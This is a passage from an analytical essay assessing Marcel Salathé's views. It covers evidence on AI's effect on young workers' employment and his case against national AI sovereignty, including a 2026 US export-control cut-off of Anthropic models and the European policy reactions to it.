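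They would dispute the stronger claim that AI played no part. In the 2025 paper, they reported that the pattern held when they excluded technology firms and jobs that people can do remotely. Their February 2026 reply to critics, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, addressed the most popular rival explanation, the sharp rise in interest rates. That explanation fits poorly because the occupations most exposed to AI are, on average, less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI.

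In the same reply they conceded that, with the control for firms, the decline becomes significant only in 2024. Other causes therefore probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. The later date makes the AI explanation more believable, since few employers could have replaced junior staff within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It also means that the charts starting in late 2022 overstate AI's effect.

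Other critics doubted the data. In *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI*, Casilli (2025) argued that economists were looking for young workers in the wrong places. The sample does exclude part-time staff, and freelancers don't appear on a payroll at all, so a young person's move from a salaried job to contract work would look like a lost job. Criticising a different study, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Reason (2025) that surveys are a poor guide to how much people really use AI, and that researchers need usage logs from companies like Anthropic. His point favours the Stanford study, which used such data.

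### What happened next

Salathé's scepticism about an "apocalypse" has held up well. In October 2025, researchers from Yale and Brookings found no sign of broad disruption in the US labour market. They described the worrying cases as "lightning strikes" rather than "house fires" (Fortune, 2025). Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) agreed in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that there was no economy-wide displacement.

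But the gap for young workers has grown. By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. The same measure gave 15 percent for July 2025, and neither figure is comparable with the original 13. Employment fell by about 11 percent in the exposed group and grew by about 10 percent in the other, and 0.89 divided by 1.10 is 0.81. Nearly half of the gap therefore comes from growth in less exposed occupations rather than job losses in exposed ones.

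Most of the adjustment came from firms hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many left. This fits the explanation of Torsten Slok of Apollo Global Management, who blames a market in which firms neither hire nor fire much (Fortune, 2026). His explanation accounts for weak entry-level hiring in general, but not for why the exposed occupations did so much worse than the others. Brynjolfsson told Fortune, "Whatever it is, it's not going away," a more cautious comment than the headlines of 2025.

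The 2026 revision also gives sceptics better arguments than they had when Salathé wrote. The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and it is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Some of it appeared before generative AI was widely used. Most seriously, the estimates that control for firms now depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation, and that control was why the 13 percent figure had been so persuasive. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused.

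As of the end of 2026, AI is probably reducing entry-level hiring in some occupations, by an unknown amount. Salathé was right if he meant only that the study didn't prove an AI jobs crisis, but the widening gap is a good reason to disagree if he meant that young people had nothing to worry about. New research also describes AI as it was months ago, often using an even older measure of exposure, as the economist Jed Kolko pointed out in EconoFact's *EFChats Transcript Kolko Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2026). Employers had little time before June 2026 to adjust their hiring to that year's agents, which can do far more of a junior programmer's work than the chatbots of 2023 could.

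## Why does he tell most countries to stop chasing AI sovereignty?

Salathé advises most governments to give up the popular goal of AI sovereignty. He made the case in 2025, first in a talk at the Swiss Software Festival and then in the Engineering Prompts post *AI Sovereignty: The Emperor Has No Clothes*. He wrote that, with very few exceptions, no country has AI sovereignty or a realistic way of getting it, and that the idea's appeal could distract countries from goals they can reach. An American decision in June 2026 showed that he was right about countries' dependence on foreign AI, but it also makes it harder to agree with him that they should simply live with it.

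### Six requirements

Salathé defines sovereignty strictly. A sovereign country can make decisions about developing and deploying AI "without external constraints, fully independently". He lists six things it would need:

1. substantial computing power under its direct control
2. computing infrastructure that other countries can't restrict
3. extensive data
4. a deep pool of engineers and researchers
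5. regulation free from outside pressure
6. its own energy supply

In his view, only the United States and possibly China have all six. Switzerland has one, talent. It makes no chips, and it has little data because it is small and cares about privacy. It also lacks energy independence, and its regulations are shaped by EU rules it has no say in. He doubts that money or political will could change this, since advanced chip manufacturing takes decades of accumulated expertise.

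Salathé thinks the European Union, with 450 million people, is big enough to match or exceed American AI capabilities, and he finds its lack of decisive action "incredibly disappointing". He acknowledges local efforts but says a serious attempt would need a "go big or go home" approach.

His second requirement is harder to meet than the first. Switzerland owns Alps, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, but has to buy the chips for its AI work from the American company Nvidia. According to Swissinfo's *Switzerland's uphill climb to AI sovereignty*, a January 2025 US decision to narrow the list of countries that could import the best AI chips was a blow to Swiss research. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025, but the US had already shown it was willing to restrict chip exports to a friendly country.

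Taken literally, the list rules out the United States too, because American AI companies rely heavily on chips made in Taiwan with Dutch machines. The United States is in a stronger position than Switzerland because it can put pressure on the countries it depends on, and a country can have more or less of this influence.

### Talent sovereignty

Salathé proposes that countries aim for "talent sovereignty", a strong supply of people who can build with AI, regardless of who made it. He writes that selling chips is good business, but that in the long run most of the wealth from AI will come from applications. Skilled people can build those applications on existing platforms, adapt foreign models to local values and rules, and spread what they know through the rest of the economy.

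He gives no figures for the claim about wealth, but it is plausible because a general-purpose technology has far more users than makers. However, a company whose product runs on someone else's model has to pay that supplier's prices, and the supplier may launch a competing product. When EPFL's Center for Digital Trust announced a conference on AI sovereignty for November 2026, it named unpredictable AI costs and US export controls as shocks that had made dependence "concrete and urgent".

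Salathé argues that Europe neglects talent and cites CSRankings, which ranks computer science departments by their professors' papers at leading conferences. For 2015 to 2025, American universities dominate the top of the list, and no EU university is in the top 20. He attributes the gap to government investment, which he says private money tends to follow. He concedes that talent is more than conference papers. The ranking also favours large departments, and it can't show how many graduates a country trains, how many stay, or whether public money caused the gap.

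Salathé works at EPFL, so he has a stake in public spending on universities and in the one national AI project he praises, the Swiss language model that EPFL helped build.

### The Swiss language model

That model is Apertus, which researchers at EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre first released in September 2025. They trained it on more than 1,000 languages and dialects, and anyone may download, study and change it. Salathé supports the project as a targeted way to adapt AI to local needs, which fits his wider argument as long as nobody expects Apertus to replace the leading American models.

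In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, the slides for a talk in May 2026, Salathé (2026) calls Apertus the best fully open academic model in the world but says it can't compare with commercial models, for reasons of resources and law. He values it because outsiders can examine the whole process of building it, which makes research on AI possible. Since he is partly praising his own institution, the praise is less convincing than the unfavourable comparison with commercial models, which he had nothing to gain from making.

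Apertus took about a year to reach an everyday product. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*, reports that the Swiss company Proton added Apertus 1.5 to its assistant in September 2026, which gave the researchers their first direct feedback from real-world use.

The project is cheap by international standards. Switzerland has spent about 100 million francs on Alps and has set aside another 20 million through 2028 for the research initiative that includes Apertus. Singapore has earmarked about 1.3 billion francs for AI projects, roughly eleven times the Swiss total.

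### From a switch to a spectrum

Salathé soon wrote a second post, *AI Sovereignty Is a Spectrum, Not a Switch*. He presents it as a correction for readers who thought he opposed investing in things like chips. They had some reason to think so, because the first post treats sovereignty as all or nothing. In it, he argues that a country needs all six items and that Switzerland, which has one, has no sovereignty at all.

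The new title therefore clarifies his advice and changes his definition. If sovereignty comes in degrees, a country can gain some of it by buying computing power, even if it never makes a chip. Governments then have to ask how much independence each investment provides, a question the first post gave them little reason to consider.

His later statements fit the second title better. In November 2025 he told Swissinfo that control at every level of the supply chain was "completely impossible" for a country like Switzerland. But he also said sovereignty would take "much bigger investments" and complained that the government was cutting research budgets instead.

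By May 2026 he was giving countries marks out of 100. His slides have one set of scores for today and one for "tomorrow":

| Dimension | US | China | EU and UK | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 100 → 100 | 75 → 70 | 45 → 55 | 50 → 50 |
| Energy | 100 → 100 | 85 → 90 | 45 → 50 | 55 → 55 |
| Data | 100 → 100 | 85 → 85 | 60 → 65 | 50 → 55 |
| Talent | 90 → 85 | 70 → 75 | 80 → 80 | 100 → 95 |
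| Putting AI to use | 100 → 100 | 35 → 40 | 55 → 60 | 70 → 75 |

He doesn't explain in the slides how he arrived at these numbers, so they are best read as an informed impression. Switzerland's total is 325 today, ahead of 285 for the EU and UK, but he expects the EU and UK to gain 25 points and Switzerland only 5. He wants Switzerland to rely on its talent, yet that is the only Swiss score he expects to fall, which fits his complaint about budget cuts.

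These scores measure how well placed a country is to use AI, which is different from sovereignty. Salathé now defines computing power as *access* to the most advanced machines, and energy as affordable electricity. In 2025 he had also asked whether another country could cut off the supply. So a country that rents everything from abroad could score well on the 2026 scale but fail the 2025 test.

### Other definitions

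In his first post, Salathé concludes that only the United States and, to a lesser extent, China have AI sovereignty, and that every other country depends on one or both of them. This follows almost directly from his strict definition of sovereignty. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) shows that if a country is sovereign only to the degree that it builds, owns and can reproduce the technology AI depends on, only those two countries qualify.

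The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) also argues that the goal itself is mistaken. It compares a country that wants its own version of everything to a cook who builds a stove before making dinner. It estimates that government spending on AI sovereignty is on course to pass $1 trillion by 2030, and argues that full control would be the worse option even if it were possible.

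Others have dropped the strict definition. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) defines sovereignty as a spectrum of strategies that increase a country's capacity to make its own decisions about AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty’s Definitional Dilemma* adds that the meaning varies across parts of the technology. For energy or data centres, it can mean anything from full domestic ownership to having enough capacity at home. Chatham House accepts that complete independence is unattainable but still looks for practical ways for middle powers to achieve "meaningful AI sovereignty".

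The Carnegie Endowment (2026) offers the most useful test of sovereignty, which is whether a country can still make choices that matter, such as switching providers, setting conditions, adapting the technology and taking part in making international rules. In SIB Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics' *Digital sovereignty* (2026), the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, similarly describes digital sovereignty as the ability to act in an interdependent world without withdrawing from it.

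Carnegie's test supports much of what Salathé recommends, because a country needs skilled people to adapt a model or move a hospital's software from one supplier to another. But those people also need another model to move to and computers to run it on, so talent sovereignty is not a complete policy.

### The cut-off of June 2026

One reader of the first post had dismissed the question of what would happen if the US "pulls the plug tomorrow" as "hypotheticals". The reader said that customers who want the best models have to choose between two large American cloud companies, and that Switzerland would not be "spinning up Opus-class capacity any time soon", referring to Anthropic's Opus model.

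On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the US Commerce Department had used national security export controls to bar the company from giving foreigners access. According to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the order applied to foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut the models off for all customers. The company probably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. In a 30 June statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said the department had lifted the controls and the company would begin restoring access the next day.

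Few people had expected this so soon. Hendrix (2026) notes in *The AI Sovereignty Problem, from Brussels to Bengaluru* that *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario AI researchers wrote to provoke debate, had placed such an event in 2029. It happened within days of the scenario's publication.

The episode strongly supports Salathé's claim of dependence. Myriam Dunn Cavelty, a security researcher at ETH Zurich, told the Swiss broadcaster SRF that Europe and Switzerland had no real alternatives to American AI. She says in SRF's *Anthropic* that France's Mistral and Switzerland's Apertus aren't at the same level, and that the US could one day do the same to OpenAI or Google. An extra billion francs for Apertus would hardly have brought it to that level by June.

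It also weakens his case for accepting the dependence. In the first post he argues that interdependence has, by and large, made the world more stable and prosperous. But interdependence restrains governments best when each side can hurt the other, and Switzerland has little to threaten the United States with in AI. Good behaviour also offers limited protection. SRF reported that the real reason for the order was unclear, because British tests had found the latest Google and OpenAI models about as capable of cyberattacks, and Washington had left those alone.

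Skilled people weren't protected either, since the order applied to people because they were foreign. Salathé had written that success would depend on having people who can build remarkable things "with the tools available to them", but in June another government decided which tools were available. Companies that build applications on foreign models have the most to lose from such a decision, and that is where he expects most of the wealth to be.

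The damage was small this time. Fable 5 had been out for only a few days, the order covered just two models, and American customers lost them as well. But *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes a lasting change. In June the president had ordered a voluntary framework to give the government early access to top models, and OpenAI had limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

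A country can use the best foreign models and still prepare for losing them. Suppose a firm gains 100 units of value a year from such a model. If it loses access for 19 days, the length of the June cut-off, it loses about 5 units. With a weaker fallback that does 60 percent of the job, it loses about 2. If it refused the foreign model altogether and used only the fallback, it would lose about 40 units a year, so Salathé is right that waiting for a domestic equivalent is a bad plan. But having the fallback is worth up to 3 units a year to this firm, and far more to a hospital or power company that can't stop for 19 days.

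A fallback doesn't require a Swiss chip industry. If a foreign government bans chip exports, a country can't buy its next machines, but those it owns keep working. It can lose access overnight to a model that runs on a foreign company's servers. Switzerland would therefore be safer with a good model it has already downloaded, enough computers in the country to run it, and staff who have practised switching to it. A month before the cut-off, the Swiss Science Council (2026) recommended a national strategy for academic computing infrastructure, though its aim was to keep research competitive. The Federal Chancellery has been more cautious, telling Swissinfo in 2025 that sovereign technology needs constant spending on equipment and staff, and that open-source models such as Apertus rely on volunteers for maintenance.

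### After the cut-off

Many people abroad concluded that their countries should pursue AI sovereignty, the conclusion Salathé had warned against. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes the main international reaction as alarm at an American "kill switch", which strengthened the case for sovereignty.

The European Commission had used the same phrase nine days before the cut-off, when it presented a Technological Sovereignty Package. Digital Watch's *‘Tech Liberation Day’* (2026) explains that the package covers chips, AI, cloud services and open-source software. One proposed law would sort cloud providers into four tiers by how "sovereign" they are and steer sensitive public contracts towards the favoured tier. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Europe’s Sovereignty Stack Is Missing the Tech* criticises the package. It goes further than the occasional local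 efforts Salathé complained about, but ranking suppliers doesn't create a European supplier that can match the American ones.

It is unclear whether what happened in June changed Salathé's mind. In September he attacked the heads of the AI companies in an interview with the Tages-Anzeiger, a Zurich newspaper. Corriere del Ticino's *«Moriremo tutti, ma non a causa dell'IA»* (2026) reports his view that these executives spread apocalyptic scenarios to protect their investments, since regulation would make it harder for new companies to compete. If he is right, Swiss customers could have fewer suppliers to switch between, which is another reason to keep a fallback.

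In November he returned to Europe's prospects in Atlantico's *L’IA va-t-elle nous tuer… ou juste laisser l’Europe sur le bas-côté ?* (2026), arguing that the real danger is a Europe so paralysed by fear that it misses the industrial revolution of its generation. This is an argument for adopting AI quickly, which for now mostly means adopting American models. Doing so would make another cut-off more damaging.
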